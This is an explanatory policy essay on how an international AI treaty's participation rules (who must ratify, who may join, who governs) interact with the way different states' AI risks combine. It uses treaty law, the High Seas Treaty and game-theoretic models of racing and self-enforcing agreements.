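# Who must join an AI treaty: near-universal participation or a small club of leading states

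## What does a participation rule decide?

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, and it binds only the states that accept it. A treaty among many states therefore needs participation rules: which states may join, which or how many must join before the obligations begin, and who runs the arrangement afterwards. Drafters usually put the rules on joining and starting near the end of the text, among the "final clauses". The United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003) describes these clauses as mostly procedural but adds that they can also affect the substance. In a treaty to limit dangerous AI, they could determine whether the treaty has any effect.

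No such treaty exists yet, but researchers have proposed caps on the scale of AI training, bans on some research, and a halt to developing superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals whose controls on training start anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ computing operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Experts also disagree about the size of the risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task.

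### From negotiation to entry into force

Negotiators first have to settle a text. The default rules for this and most of what follows come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Under it, an international conference adopts a text if two-thirds of the states present and voting approve, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Adoption fixes the wording but doesn't commit any state to the substance. Only the procedural clauses, such as those on how states join and when the treaty takes effect, apply from that moment.

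States next sign the treaty. A few treaties let a state bind itself just by signing, but this is rare when many states take part. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) explains that a signature normally shows only that the state intends to take steps towards joining. The state's only duty in the meantime is not to do things that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. That duty ends if the state makes clear that it does not mean to join.

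Ratification is the formal act by which a state that has signed a treaty agrees to be bound by it. The gap between signing and ratifying gives the government time to win approval at home and pass any laws it needs. There is generally no deadline, so the gap can last for decades. Even after its parliament has approved the treaty, the state must deliver a signed document to the depositary, which is the official, government or organisation that keeps the original text, collects these documents and announces when enough have arrived for the treaty to take effect. The UN says its Secretary-General is the depositary for more than 600 treaties. A state that never signed can usually join in one step, called accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

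Even a state that has ratified a treaty may owe very little at first. A treaty binds the states that have ratified it only once it enters into force, and the treaty itself normally sets the condition for that. Until then, a state that has ratified has the same interim duty as a signatory, and only while entry into force is "not unduly delayed", in the words of the Vienna Convention. An AI treaty could have a hundred ratifications and still not limit any training runs, because its condition for entry into force had not been met. States can agree to apply a treaty provisionally while they wait, but any of them can normally stop by telling the others that it no longer intends to join.

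Once the treaty is in force, its parties must carry it out in good faith, and states that join later take on the same obligations when their membership takes effect. States outside the treaty have no obligations under it unless they consent. The only exception is that a treaty rule can in time become part of customary international law and bind them that way, but this is hard to count on for a technology that changes every few months.

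The High Seas Treaty, which protects marine life in waters beyond any country's jurisdiction, recently went through the whole sequence. According to *BBNJ Agreement Enters into Force* (2026), a report from the sustainable-development think tank IISD, governments adopted the text in June 2023 after nearly two decades of talks and opened it for signature that September. The sixtieth ratification came in September 2025, and the treaty entered into force 120 days later, on 17 January 2026. It then had 145 signatories and 83 parties, so at least 62 of the signatories were not yet bound by its main obligations.

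The United States was one of them. It signed on the first possible day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Biodiversity Beyond National Jurisdiction (BBNJ) Agreement (or High Seas Treaty)* (2026), and President Biden sent the treaty to the Senate in December 2024. The Senate had still not acted when the treaty took effect without the United States. Other states kept joining, and the treaty had 100 parties by late September 2026, according to the High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026).

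### Who must be in, who may join and who governs

People who argue about the "membership" of an AI treaty can easily be arguing about different things.

A participation rule can decide who must join before the treaty binds anyone. A minimum-participation clause delays entry into force until a stated number, share or list of states has ratified the treaty. If the drafters leave this clause out, the Vienna Convention's default requires every state that negotiated the treaty to consent. The UN's lawyers reported in 2003 that this default had never applied to any treaty deposited with the Secretary-General, because universal participation is so hard to get. The minimums that drafters set vary widely. A 1956 convention against slavery needed two states, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court needed sixty, and the agreement that set up the University for Peace needed ten from more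 than one continent. Some treaties list the required states by name, while others use a weighted threshold, which counts states by their share of something, such as emissions or computing power.

The clause's minimum has to be met only once. If parties later withdraw and their number drops below the minimum, the treaty stays in force unless its own text provides otherwise. Suppose the other parties ratified an AI treaty only because one frontier state did (a state where developers build, or could soon build, the most advanced AI systems). If that state later withdrew, the others would by default remain bound to each other.

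Who may join is a separate matter. Many treaties that aim at universal membership are open to "all states". Other treaties are closed, such as a 1998 agreement on technical rules for vehicles that admits only members of the UN's economic commission for Europe and a few related categories of country and organisation. A club here means an agreement limited to a few states, which may give its members benefits that it denies to outsiders.

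Even if a treaty is open to "all states", someone has to decide what counts as a state. The UN Secretary-General follows the General Assembly on this and, according to the UN's lawyers, will not accept ratification documents from Taiwan. Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, therefore could not join an AI treaty deposited with the UN in the usual way. The drafters would need some other means of bringing those factories under the rules.

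A treaty must also settle who governs, meaning who interprets the rules, runs inspections and changes the limits. The Convention on Cluster Munitions lets two-thirds of the parties present and voting adopt an amendment, so every member has a say. Scher and colleagues' draft AI agreement aims for global participation but starts with a governing council of only the United States and China, partly because an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer parties have to approve each change. Other governments might not accept that, but an objection to who controls the agreement is not an argument for waiting until everyone has joined.

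The answers can be combined fairly freely. A treaty could enter into force after two ratifications, stay open to every state and give each member one vote. Another could require a hundred ratifications but let five states make the decisions.

### Why one missing state can matter so much

How much harm an absent state does depends on the kind of danger. Some risks are additive, meaning that the total is the sum of each state's contribution, so a given cut lowers it by the same amount whatever other states do. Carbon dioxide is an example. A tonne of it warms the planet by about the same amount whether it comes from Poland or Peru. If ten countries each emit a tenth of the total and nine of them stop, emissions fall by nine-tenths. Climate damage can rise faster than emissions do, but the additive model is a good enough approximation here. A climate treaty that covers half the world's emissions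 can therefore achieve roughly half of what a universal treaty could.

Now suppose that ten countries could each build an AI system that escapes human control, and that one such system would be enough to harm everyone. Borders would offer no protection, and Scholefield and colleagues list cross-border harm among the main reasons researchers give for wanting international rules on AI. If nine of the countries stop and the tenth carries on, most of the danger may remain. The tenth country's restraint would have achieved little while the other nine were still building, but once they have stopped, it could reduce the danger more than all of their restraint has so far.

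A risk is non-additive when the total depends on how states' contributions combine, so the value of restraining one state depends on who else is holding back. A holdout is a state that could create the risk but stays outside the treaty. With this kind of risk, a single holdout can undo much of what the members' restraint achieved.

Restraint can help even when some countries stay out. If nine out of ten countries hold back, fewer attempts are made and the chance of disaster falls, unless the tenth is close to certain to cause one by itself. Scher and colleagues think a halt has to cover every country to work, but they still guess that a pause by the United States alone would gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The case for worrying about every last holdout applies to catastrophic risks, where one failure is enough to cause the disaster. The losses from AI-assisted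 fraud, by contrast, probably grow roughly in line with the amount of fraud, so an agreement on it could do a lot of good with half the world outside it.

### The trouble with high and low thresholds

Suppose a treaty takes effect only once every state that could build the most dangerous systems has ratified it. No member then has to hold back while a rival outside the treaty carries on, because the limits apply to all of these states or to none. But any one of them can stop the treaty from binding anybody, even without openly refusing to join. It can sign and praise the treaty but leave it unratified in its legislature, since ratification has no deadline.

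According to the United Nations' lawyers, requiring specific categories of state to join ensures that the crucial ones are parties from the outset, but it normally delays entry into force. The delay can be severe, as their record of commodity trade agreements shows. The 2001 cocoa agreement needed at least five exporting countries with 80% of listed exports, plus importing countries with 60% of listed imports. It was one of six successive cocoa agreements since 1972, five of which had never definitively entered into force by the lawyers' 2003 count.

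Governments often avoided the problem by bringing commodity agreements into force provisionally among whichever of them were ready. This is sensible for a commodity such as cocoa. For AI, it would largely defeat the purpose of a high threshold, because a provisional agreement among willing states is in effect a low threshold, and the unwilling state may be the one everybody is worried about.

A low bar has the opposite fault, since it can bring a treaty into force without the states that matter most. The anti-slavery convention could safely start with two members, because a state that ends slavery on its own territory does good there whatever its neighbours do. A cap on AI training is different because only a handful of the world's more than 190 states host leading AI developers. A clause that required any sixty ratifications could be met without any of those few states, and the treaty would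 then be valid but most of the governments it bound would have no means of doing what it prohibited.

Starting with a low threshold might still be worthwhile if the early members draw in the rest, and the High Seas Treaty did go from 60 parties to 100 in about a year. Forty more parties are real progress for a treaty whose benefits grow with each new member, but for a non-additive risk they may matter less than ratification by one critical state.

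The dilemma is more severe when more states could be the dangerous holdout. If there are only two, requiring both to join is a modest demand, and each can see what the other is doing with its veto. If there are twenty, a treaty that requires all of them gives each one a veto, while a treaty that requires only fifteen leaves five states where the system could still be built.

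## How much risk remains when one state stays out?

The danger that remains when one state stays out depends on how the risks from different states combine. Five invented states, whose numbers are not estimates for real countries, illustrate the range. Over the years that a treaty covers, state A has a 20% chance of causing a global catastrophe with AI, B has a 15% chance, C 5%, D 2% and E 1%. Assume for now that joining the treaty cuts a state's risk to zero.

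The probability of a disaster can't be found by adding up each state's risk, because ten states at 15% each would come to 150%. Here, addition would give a total of 43% without a treaty, and C's membership would lower the total by five percentage points whoever else had joined. How the risks should be combined depends on why AI projects go wrong. The states' risks could be independent, come from a shared cause, depend only on whichever state is furthest ahead, or grow with the rivalry between them.

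### Independent risks

Suppose each state's project succeeds or fails for its own reasons, like separate rolls of dice. The world escapes only if every state outside the treaty avoids disaster, so the chances of escape multiply:

total risk = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability for state i, and ∏ means multiplying over all the states outside the treaty. Without a treaty, the total is 1 − (0.80 × 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99), or 37.3%. If only A and B join, it falls to 7.8%. If everyone except A joins, it is 20%, so the two-member treaty leaves much less risk than the four-member one.

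To find what state i's membership is worth, take the total with i outside and subtract the total with i inside. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

value of adding state i = pᵢ × ∏(1 − pⱼ)

where j now runs over the other outsiders. The formula has a simple reading: i's membership prevents a catastrophe only if i would have caused one and nobody else would have. Each time another outsider joins, a factor smaller than one drops out of the product, so the value of recruiting i goes up. C is worth 3.3 points if it joins first, 4.9 points if it joins after A and B, and the full 5 points if it joins last.

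*You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) derives the same pattern for airline security. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline. Screening is worth p × (L − X) to the airline, where p is the chance that a bomb gets in through its own check-in and explodes on its own plane, L is the loss from an explosion, and X is its expected loss from other airlines' bags. As other airlines start to screen, X shrinks and screening becomes more worthwhile.

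How much this matters depends on how large the risks are. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths studied a similar effect among separate threats to human survival, and in a discussion of their study Elga agreed that it makes very little difference when every risk is close to zero. If two states each pose a 1% risk, the first to join removes 0.99 percentage points of risk and the second removes 1. If each poses a 75% risk, the first removes about 19 points and the second removes 75. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, does use 75% as the risk from developing AI at full speed, a figure he takes from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. So people who think the risk is very high have more reason to worry about the last holdout, even if they believe that states' risks are independent.

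When the states' risks are moderate and independent, it makes sense to recruit the most dangerous states first and not wait for the rest, because A and B together account for 29.5 of the 37.3 points. Even if A refuses to join, the other four can still remove 17.3 points, so no single state can block the whole benefit.

### A shared cause

Treating the risks as independent means assuming that when one project fails, this is no guide to whether the next one will. That is doubtful for AI, since developers in different countries use much the same methods. Suppose there is a 30% chance that building a very capable system safely is beyond anyone with today's knowledge. In that case each builder fails 90% of the time, and otherwise every builder succeeds. With n builders,

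total risk = 0.3 × (1 − 0.1ⁿ)

The risk is 27% with one builder and 29.7% with two, so if one of the two stops, about nine tenths of the risk remains. If the two 27% risks were independent, the total would be 46.7%, and one builder stopping would remove 42% of it. With five builders, the first to join the treaty and stop lowers the total risk by less than 0.003 percentage points, while the last lowers it by 27 points.

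A to E can follow this pattern and keep their individual risks if all of the danger comes from a shared 30% chance that safe building is impossible. When it is impossible, A fails two times in three, B half the time and C one time in six, while D and E fail less often. Without a treaty the total risk is 26.2%, which is lower than if their risks were independent because many of the failures would happen in the same circumstances. But a treaty that everyone except A joins still leaves a 20% risk, about three quarters of the total. C's joining cuts the risk by 0.8 percentage points if it joins first and by 4.5 points if it joins after A and B.

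In the extreme case, two projects would fail in exactly the same circumstances, so running both is no riskier than running one. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, a paper about AI systems that build better AI systems, Conitzer (2026) writes that the truth probably lies between that case and one where the two projects' risks add up.

Scher and colleagues, who want a halt to cover every country, come close to assuming that the risk has the same cause whichever state develops the AI. They argue that research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) is too immature and the problem too hard for anyone to go ahead. If they are right, stopping one careful state helps little while another careful state continues. If safety depends mostly on how good a particular laboratory is, their case for covering every country is weaker, though a careless holdout would still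 matter.

Evidence on whether dangerous flaws in different models share a cause or arise independently could come well before any catastrophe. A shared cause looks more likely if laboratories that train their models in different ways keep finding the same dangerous behaviour. Independent causes look more likely if a serious flaw appears in one company's model and careful tests elsewhere don't find it. The evidence will be hard to interpret because laboratories copy each other, so a common flaw may come from a common technique that they could replace.

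Research is also unusually valuable when the risks share a cause. If new findings cut the chance that safe building is impossible from 30% to 10%, the risk from two builders falls from 29.7% to 9.9%, a far larger reduction than a treaty could achieve by stopping only one of them. The main benefit of a partial treaty might therefore be to give researchers more time, as long as the states outside it use the results.

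### When the most advanced state sets the danger

The risk may depend only on the most advanced system. People might be able to use stronger systems to contain or defend against weaker ones, but they would have no defence against the strongest. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), for instance, models the risk of disaster as depending only on how far the more capable of two firms has moved beyond a safety threshold.

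If the ranking of A to E by risk is also their ranking by capability, then

total risk = the largest pᵢ among the states outside

Without a treaty, the risk is 20%. It falls to 15% if A joins, to 5% if A and B join, and to 2% if C joins as well. C's membership lowers the risk only if A and B are both in. If everyone except A joins, the risk stays at 20%.

Economists know this structure from work on public goods, which are things that benefit everyone whether or not they helped to pay. The usual assumption is that the supply of a public good is the sum of what each person contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that other rules are possible. Under the weakest-link rule, the amount everybody gets is the smallest individual contribution:

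X = min xᵢ

*Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) retells his example of a circular island whose inhabitants each build a stretch of dyke. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so raising any other stretch protects nobody.

Frontier risk looks different at first, because it depends on a maximum. It becomes a weakest-link problem when restated in terms of restraint. Let K be the highest capability that any state could reach during the treaty, and cᵢ the capability that state i does reach. Its restraint is the difference, xᵢ = K − cᵢ. Then

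highest capability = K − lowest restraint

The danger depends on the most capable AI that any state builds, so it depends on the state that restrains itself least. If one state doesn't hold back at all, the restraint of the others makes no difference.

This makes the least willing state very important. Caparrós and Finus (2016), in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*, describe the standard argument that the least interested party limits everyone's effort, because the others would waste any effort beyond its level. Likewise, C has no safety reason to stop while A keeps building. In their own model, cooperation between states that differ fails without payments, but with suitable payments even an agreement that includes everyone can be stable. Members of an AI treaty of this kind might do better to spend money on bringing in the most reluctant frontier state than on many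 states that are easy to recruit.

The pure rule is probably too strict. Arce and Sandler argue that the extreme forms are uncommon among international problems, and they prefer what they call "weaker-link" goods. For these the smallest contribution counts most, but larger ones still do some good. Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, gives a formula for the cases in between:

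X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The formula orders the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight w. If every weight is one, the formula is an ordinary sum. If the first weight is one and the rest are zero, it is the weakest-link rule. For AI, the second weight is unlikely to be zero. A better system in country A doesn't make country B's harmless, especially if A's government is unwilling or unable to use its system to protect other countries.

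Under Hirshleifer's other rule, best-shot, the total equals the largest contribution, X = max xᵢ. This fits problems where one success is enough for everyone, such as finding a vaccine. Some safety research is similar, since a reliable way to control advanced systems would help every country if its discoverer published it. A treaty could therefore need different members for different tasks. Its limits on building would have to cover the least restrained state, while its research programme would mainly need the states with the best researchers. Voluntary effort often falls short under a best-shot rule because everyone can wait for someone else to act. Hirshleifer found that the shortfall tends to be worse under this rule than when contributions are simply added, and milder under the weakest-link rule.

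Researchers could test the frontier rule, that danger comes mainly from the most advanced models, by checking whether models a year behind the best still cause serious harm once defenders have something better. If the older models do, the states in second and third place matter too.

### Race pressure

All of these calculations treat a state's own risk as fixed, but a government or company that fears a rival may test less and take chances it would otherwise refuse. The probability for state i can then have two parts:

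pᵢ = bᵢ + rᵢ

The first part, bᵢ, is the risk the state would run at its own pace. The second, rᵢ, is the extra risk from hurrying, and it disappears when no close rival is still racing.

Suppose that racing each other accounts for half of A's risk and half of B's, that C, D and E are too far behind to affect anyone's pace, and that failures are otherwise independent. Without a treaty, the total risk is 37.3%, as before. If A joins alone, its risk falls to zero and B's falls from 15% to 7.5%, so the total falls to 14.7%. Without the race effect, it would fall only to 21.7%. If B then joins too, the total falls to 7.8%. A's membership removes 22.6 points of risk and B's removes 6.9, so here the early member reduces risk more than the late one. Without the race effect, the same two steps would remove 15.7 and 13.8 points.

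The two leaders, A and B, could reduce the risk without stopping development. If they agreed not to race and each kept building at its own pace, the total risk would fall from 37.3% to 23.3%, even with C, D and E all outside the agreement. If everyone except A joined, the remaining risk would be 10% rather than 20%, because A would have nobody to race.

Gan tries to quantify race pressure in a companion paper about companies, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). In its model, each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Finishing sooner improves its chance of a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all of them. Adding laboratories doesn't raise the industry's risk in the model if everyone keeps to the same pace, so any increase must come from the laboratories hurrying each other. The chance of catastrophe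 is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. With three laboratories, a common rule that binds them all lowers the chance from 75% to 6%.

One laboratory's restraint reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If only one laboratory adopts the rule's slow pace, the other two cut the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves. Extra safety work doesn't remove the pressure to race either. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every laboratory uses for safety from 5% to 25%, the three race harder and the risk is still 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limits their pace.

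These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The 75% is an input from the AI Futures Project's scenario, and Gan fits the strength of competition so that three laboratories race at the scenario's speed. In some versions of the model, rivals speed up when one laboratory shows a little restraint. B could therefore speed up when A stops, rather than slow down as I assumed in my example.

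In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. A game between volunteers is very different from a government's decision, but official and academic accounts describe similar pressures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that countries may face a trade-off between advancing AI and making it safe, particularly if they think others aren't taking comparable measures. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

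The experiment's result is also a reason to worry about C, because a deal between A and B could bring the lead within C's reach for the first time, and C might then start to race. Developers' schedules would be better evidence than the experiment. If developers shorten their safety tests after a rival's release and lengthen them after a rival's delay, race pressure is real and a deal between leaders should relieve it.

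### The five states compared

The table gives the remaining risk under each rule, and then the value of recruiting C at two different moments.

| How the risks combine | No treaty | A and B join | All but A join | C's value if first | C's value after A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sum | 43% | 8% | 20% | 5 points | 5 points |
| Independent | 37.3% | 7.8% | 20% | 3.3 points | 4.9 points |
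| Shared cause | 26.2% | 7.4% | 20% | 0.8 points | 4.5 points |
| Frontier | 20% | 5% | 20% | 0 points | 3 points |
| Race pressure | 37.3% | 7.8% | 10% | 3.3 points | 4.9 points |

A treaty between A and B removes at least 70% of the risk in every row, partly because the example makes C much less dangerous than B. If C's risk were also 15%, the same treaty would only reduce the risk from 20% to 15% under the frontier rule. The case for a small club therefore depends on a clear gap between its members and the next most dangerous state.

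The rules' results differ most when the leader, A, is the only state that stays out. About a quarter of the original risk then remains under race pressure, just over half if the risks are independent, three quarters with the shared cause, and all of it under the frontier rule. Negotiators who don't know which rule is right should be much more reluctant to start without A than without E, because E's absence leaves 1% of the original risk in every row.

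Different harms probably follow different rules. Losing control of a very capable system fits the shared-cause and frontier rules best, because all builders may face the same difficulty and the strongest systems are the hardest to control. Race pressure could increase this risk. Accidents caused by local practice are closer to independent. If a military AI system misreads a warning because its operators tested it badly, the failure has little to do with how another country tests its own systems.

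Misuse is often a weakest-link problem, because people who want to cause harm can choose where to go. Heal and Kunreuther make this point about terrorists, who look for the airline with the weakest security, so better screening at one airline raises the danger at others. Similarly, a group seeking an AI system's help to make a biological weapon could use a model from whichever country had the laxest rules. If four of five states had strict safeguards, the group might mostly just turn to the fifth.

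The damage could also spread further than it does from a bomb, which destroys one plane. Heal and Kunreuther contrast this with a computer virus, which can enter a network through one unprotected machine and damage all the others. If no other machine is protected, the benefit of protecting one's own shrinks towards zero as the network grows. A dangerous AI model that anyone can download is more like the virus.

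### When members still carry some risk

A state that joins a treaty still faces some risk, because members may cheat, the treaty may permit some dangerous work, and existing systems can still fail. Gan's model of two countries separates the danger of using a powerful system from the danger of training a stronger one. A pause ends only the danger from training, though safety research during the pause gradually reduces the danger from use.

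A simple correction is to assume that each member keeps a fraction of its original risk. If the risks are independent and members keep a tenth, a treaty between A and B leaves 11.0% and a universal treaty leaves 4.2%. If members of the universal treaty keep a fifth, it leaves 8.4%, slightly more than the 7.8% left by a treaty between A and B alone that eliminates both members' risk. Wide membership therefore isn't worth having if it requires weak inspection of the most dangerous members.

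Restraint by members can also change what outsiders do, which fixed probabilities don't capture. In Gan's model of a leading country and a follower, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both race, with a 67% chance that it starts with the leader and a 13% chance that it starts with the follower. If the leader alone pauses for a year and continues its safety research, the risk falls to 29%. If both pause for a year, it falls to 27%, so the follower's participation seems to reduce the risk by only two more percentage points.

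The second country's participation helps mainly by making a longer pause possible, because a leader that pauses alone for more than about twelve months loses its lead. A two-year joint pause lowers the risk to 7%. These results assume that the danger from both countries ends as soon as one of them safely completes its most advanced system, perhaps because it can then protect everyone. Without that assumption, the risk is 99% in a race, 94% if the leader pauses alone for a year, and 79% if both countries pause for two years.

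Badly timed restraint can increase the total risk. Gan tests a rule that slows the leader whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling. The rule lowers the leader's own risk from 75% to 65% when Gan ignores the follower, but it raises the total risk from 80% to 97% when the follower is racing. This is because the rule slows the leader mostly near the end, when systems are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to catch up. A rule that holds the leader's capability research to 5% of its computing power from the start, and requires more safety work, cuts the total risk to 41%.

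## When do states join, and what does a minimum-participation clause change?

A government may gain little from joining a treaty even when its membership greatly benefits the world, because it bears the full burden of limiting its AI development and shares the benefit with everyone else. Whether governments limit development anyway depends partly on how the risks combine, as a two-player game shows.

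### Two states, each with a dangerous project

Conitzer imagines two players, A and B, which could be companies or countries. Each decides whether to start a project in which AI systems build better AI systems. A player gains 1 from its own project and nothing from the other's. Each project does expected damage r to each player, so if the risks are additive, two projects do expected damage 2r to each. When r = 3/4, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first in each cell.

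| Additive risk, r = 3/4 | B builds | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds** | −0.5, −0.5 | 0.25, −0.75 |
| **A holds back** | −0.75, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by building whether or not B does. It gets −0.5 rather than −0.75 if B builds, and 0.25 rather than 0 if B holds back. B is in the same position, so both build and get −0.5, although each would get 0 if neither built.

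Now take the extreme case of a shared cause, in which a second project adds no danger and two projects do damage r, the same as one. With r = 3/2 the payoffs become:

| Non-additive risk, r = 3/2 | B builds | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds** | −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, −1.5 |
| **A holds back** | −1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Here A's best choice depends on B's. If B holds back, A prefers to hold back too. If B builds, the danger exists anyway, so A may as well build too and have the benefits. Both holding back and both building are equilibria, meaning that neither player gains by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts.

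Conitzer illustrates this with a house divided into two flats. The house may be so flammable that a candle in either flat would burn it all down. Both tenants like candles, but neither would light one if the other didn't. If one tenant lights candles anyway, the other protects nobody by going without. Conitzer finds it odd that both would end up lighting candles, and suggests habit as the best explanation. Both used to light tiny, harmless candles, and then one day the shops had only very large ones. AI developers are similarly used to everyone pushing ahead with development.

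Whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends as much on r, which also differs between the two examples, as on whether the risks are additive. If r is 3/2 and the risks are additive, each player holds back whatever the other does. If r is 3/4 and the risks are non-additive, both players build and both come out ahead. The next table shows the game for all values of r and adds an intermediate case, where a second project does half as much extra damage as the first.

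| Extra damage from a second project | Both build and both gain | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Each holds back regardless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much as the first | r below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | never | above 1 |
| Half as much | r below 0.67 | 0.67 to 1 | 1 to 2 | above 2 |
| None | r below 1 | never | above 1 | never |

The situation is therefore a stag hunt only if the risks overlap and each government believes that its own project would do its country more harm than good. A government that thinks the benefits to its country outweigh the harm will build even if it is certain that its rival won't.

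In a stag hunt, the only thing that stops A from holding back is the fear that B won't. In the fully non-additive game, A should hold back if it thinks the chance that B will too is greater than 1/r. This threshold is 67% when r is 3/2 and 33% when r is 3, so players who think the danger is greater need less assurance that the other will hold back.

A minimum-participation clause can make it safe for A to ratify before B does. If the treaty bound A as soon as A ratified, A would risk the worst outcome in the table, −1.5. Under the clause, the treaty binds nobody until both have ratified, so A remains free to build for as long as B stays out. Once both are in, neither gains by leaving. They would still need some inspection, since a state that suspects the other of building has a reason to build too.

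The same clause also gets both states to ratify in the prisoner's dilemma, because each then chooses between 0 with the treaty and −0.5 without it. But after ratifying, a member that secretly builds while the other holds back gets 0.25 rather than 0, so the treaty will last only if inspections and penalties remove that gain.

### When two rivals restrain themselves

Fudenberg and Koh study a race between two firms, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower pace. Once the leading system gets ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, permanent racing is not an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does. In between,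 racing and restraint are both equilibria, and a small loss from slowing down alone can be enough to keep the firms racing, which is the worse outcome for them. In one example, a leader that slows until its rival catches up, and then has to race again, earns only 1.5% less than a leader that races throughout. Secrecy makes restraint harder in this middle range. If each firm sees the other's progress only after a delay, a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds, and beyond a certain delay the firms can't sustain joint restraint.

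Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can each race to superintelligence or pause to make it safe. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe for both. The result depends on the ratio of how bad losing control would be to how good winning safely would be. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with uncertainty about the technology set low, the model's formulas imply that each state prefers to pause if the other does once this ratio exceeds about 1.6. Above about 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced. Between these thresholds the states are in a stag hunt, and each needs assurance that the other will pause. A state that is behind needs a higher ratio to join a mutual pause. If the leader has a 73% chance of winning an even race, its threshold is 0.4 and its rival's is 2.8.

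In both models, self-interest alone can sustain restraint if governments are frightened enough, but both have only two players. Roussel and colleagues expect that additional states would make a moratorium harder to sustain. Their model also assumes that the race ends when one side wins, so it leaves out the danger that a loser would create by carrying on.

### Why treaties among many states tend to be small

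When many states share a problem, staying outside a treaty becomes more attractive, because the others may solve most of the problem anyway. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) starts from the fact that no third party can enforce a treaty between countries. The treaty must therefore be self-enforcing, meaning that no member would gain by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would gain by joining (external stability).

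Suppose there are ten identical states. A state that holds back gives up 3.5 and provides a benefit of 1 to every state, including itself, so the risk is additive. A state that holds back alone has a net loss of 2.5, but if all ten hold back, each has a net gain of 6.5. Suppose also that treaty members do whatever is best for them as a group, and drop the treaty if it isn't worth having.

| Members | Gain to each member | Gain to each outsider |
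|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 0 (they don't act) | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 8 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – |

Only a treaty with four members passes both tests. If one of the four leaves, the other three give up and the leaver loses its 0.5. If a fifth state joins, it gets 1.5 instead of the 4 it had outside, so it stays out. Ten members would be much better for everyone than four, but each member would do even better by leaving while the other nine carried on.

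The four-member treaty achieves 40% of the total gain that full membership would bring. With a hundred states instead of ten, the stable treaty still has four members but achieves only 4%. Barrett similarly concluded from two models, one of them a game that the countries repeat indefinitely, that self-enforcing agreements can improve little on no cooperation when many countries share a resource.

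Higher stakes can reduce participation. If each state's restraint is worth 3 to every state instead of 1, two members are enough to make a treaty worthwhile, so the stable treaty shrinks from four members to two and achieves 20% of the possible gain. The problem is then serious enough that other states can stay out and count on the two to carry on.

Differences between real states can make a treaty harder to sustain. Finus (2008), in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*, reports results from a climate model with twelve regions. Full cooperation would raise global welfare over a century from $1,960 billion to $6,031 billion, but under the model's basic assumptions no treaty of any size is stable. An efficient treaty would make most of the emission cuts where they are cheapest, such as in China, while much of the benefit would go to regions such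 as the European Union. China would therefore be worse off inside the treaty and would leave.

In that model, a treaty between the United States, China, central and eastern Europe and a group of energy exporters becomes stable if members share the gains in proportion to their emissions, and it achieves about 36% of the possible improvement. Letting members turn newcomers away also makes some small treaties stable, because it keeps out states that would take a share of the benefits and drive others to leave. The climate figures are old and Finus warns against relying on them, but the reasons for the instability would apply to any treaty whose costs and benefits fall on different states.

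The comparison with climate treaties works best for AI where the total risk is roughly the sum of each country's contribution. Outsiders to an AI treaty might gain even more than outsiders to a climate treaty, since they could benefit from some extra safety and also take over markets that the members had given up.

### Making each ratification count

A minimum-participation clause changes what happens when a state refuses to join. Suppose the ten-state treaty needs eight ratifications and seven states have ratified. If the eighth state ratifies, it gets 4.5. If it refuses, the treaty never takes effect and the state gets 0. Without the clause, the seven would have gone ahead and the eighth would have got 7 by staying out. The clause leaves the burden and benefits of restraint unchanged, but makes the treaty depend on the eighth state's ratification.

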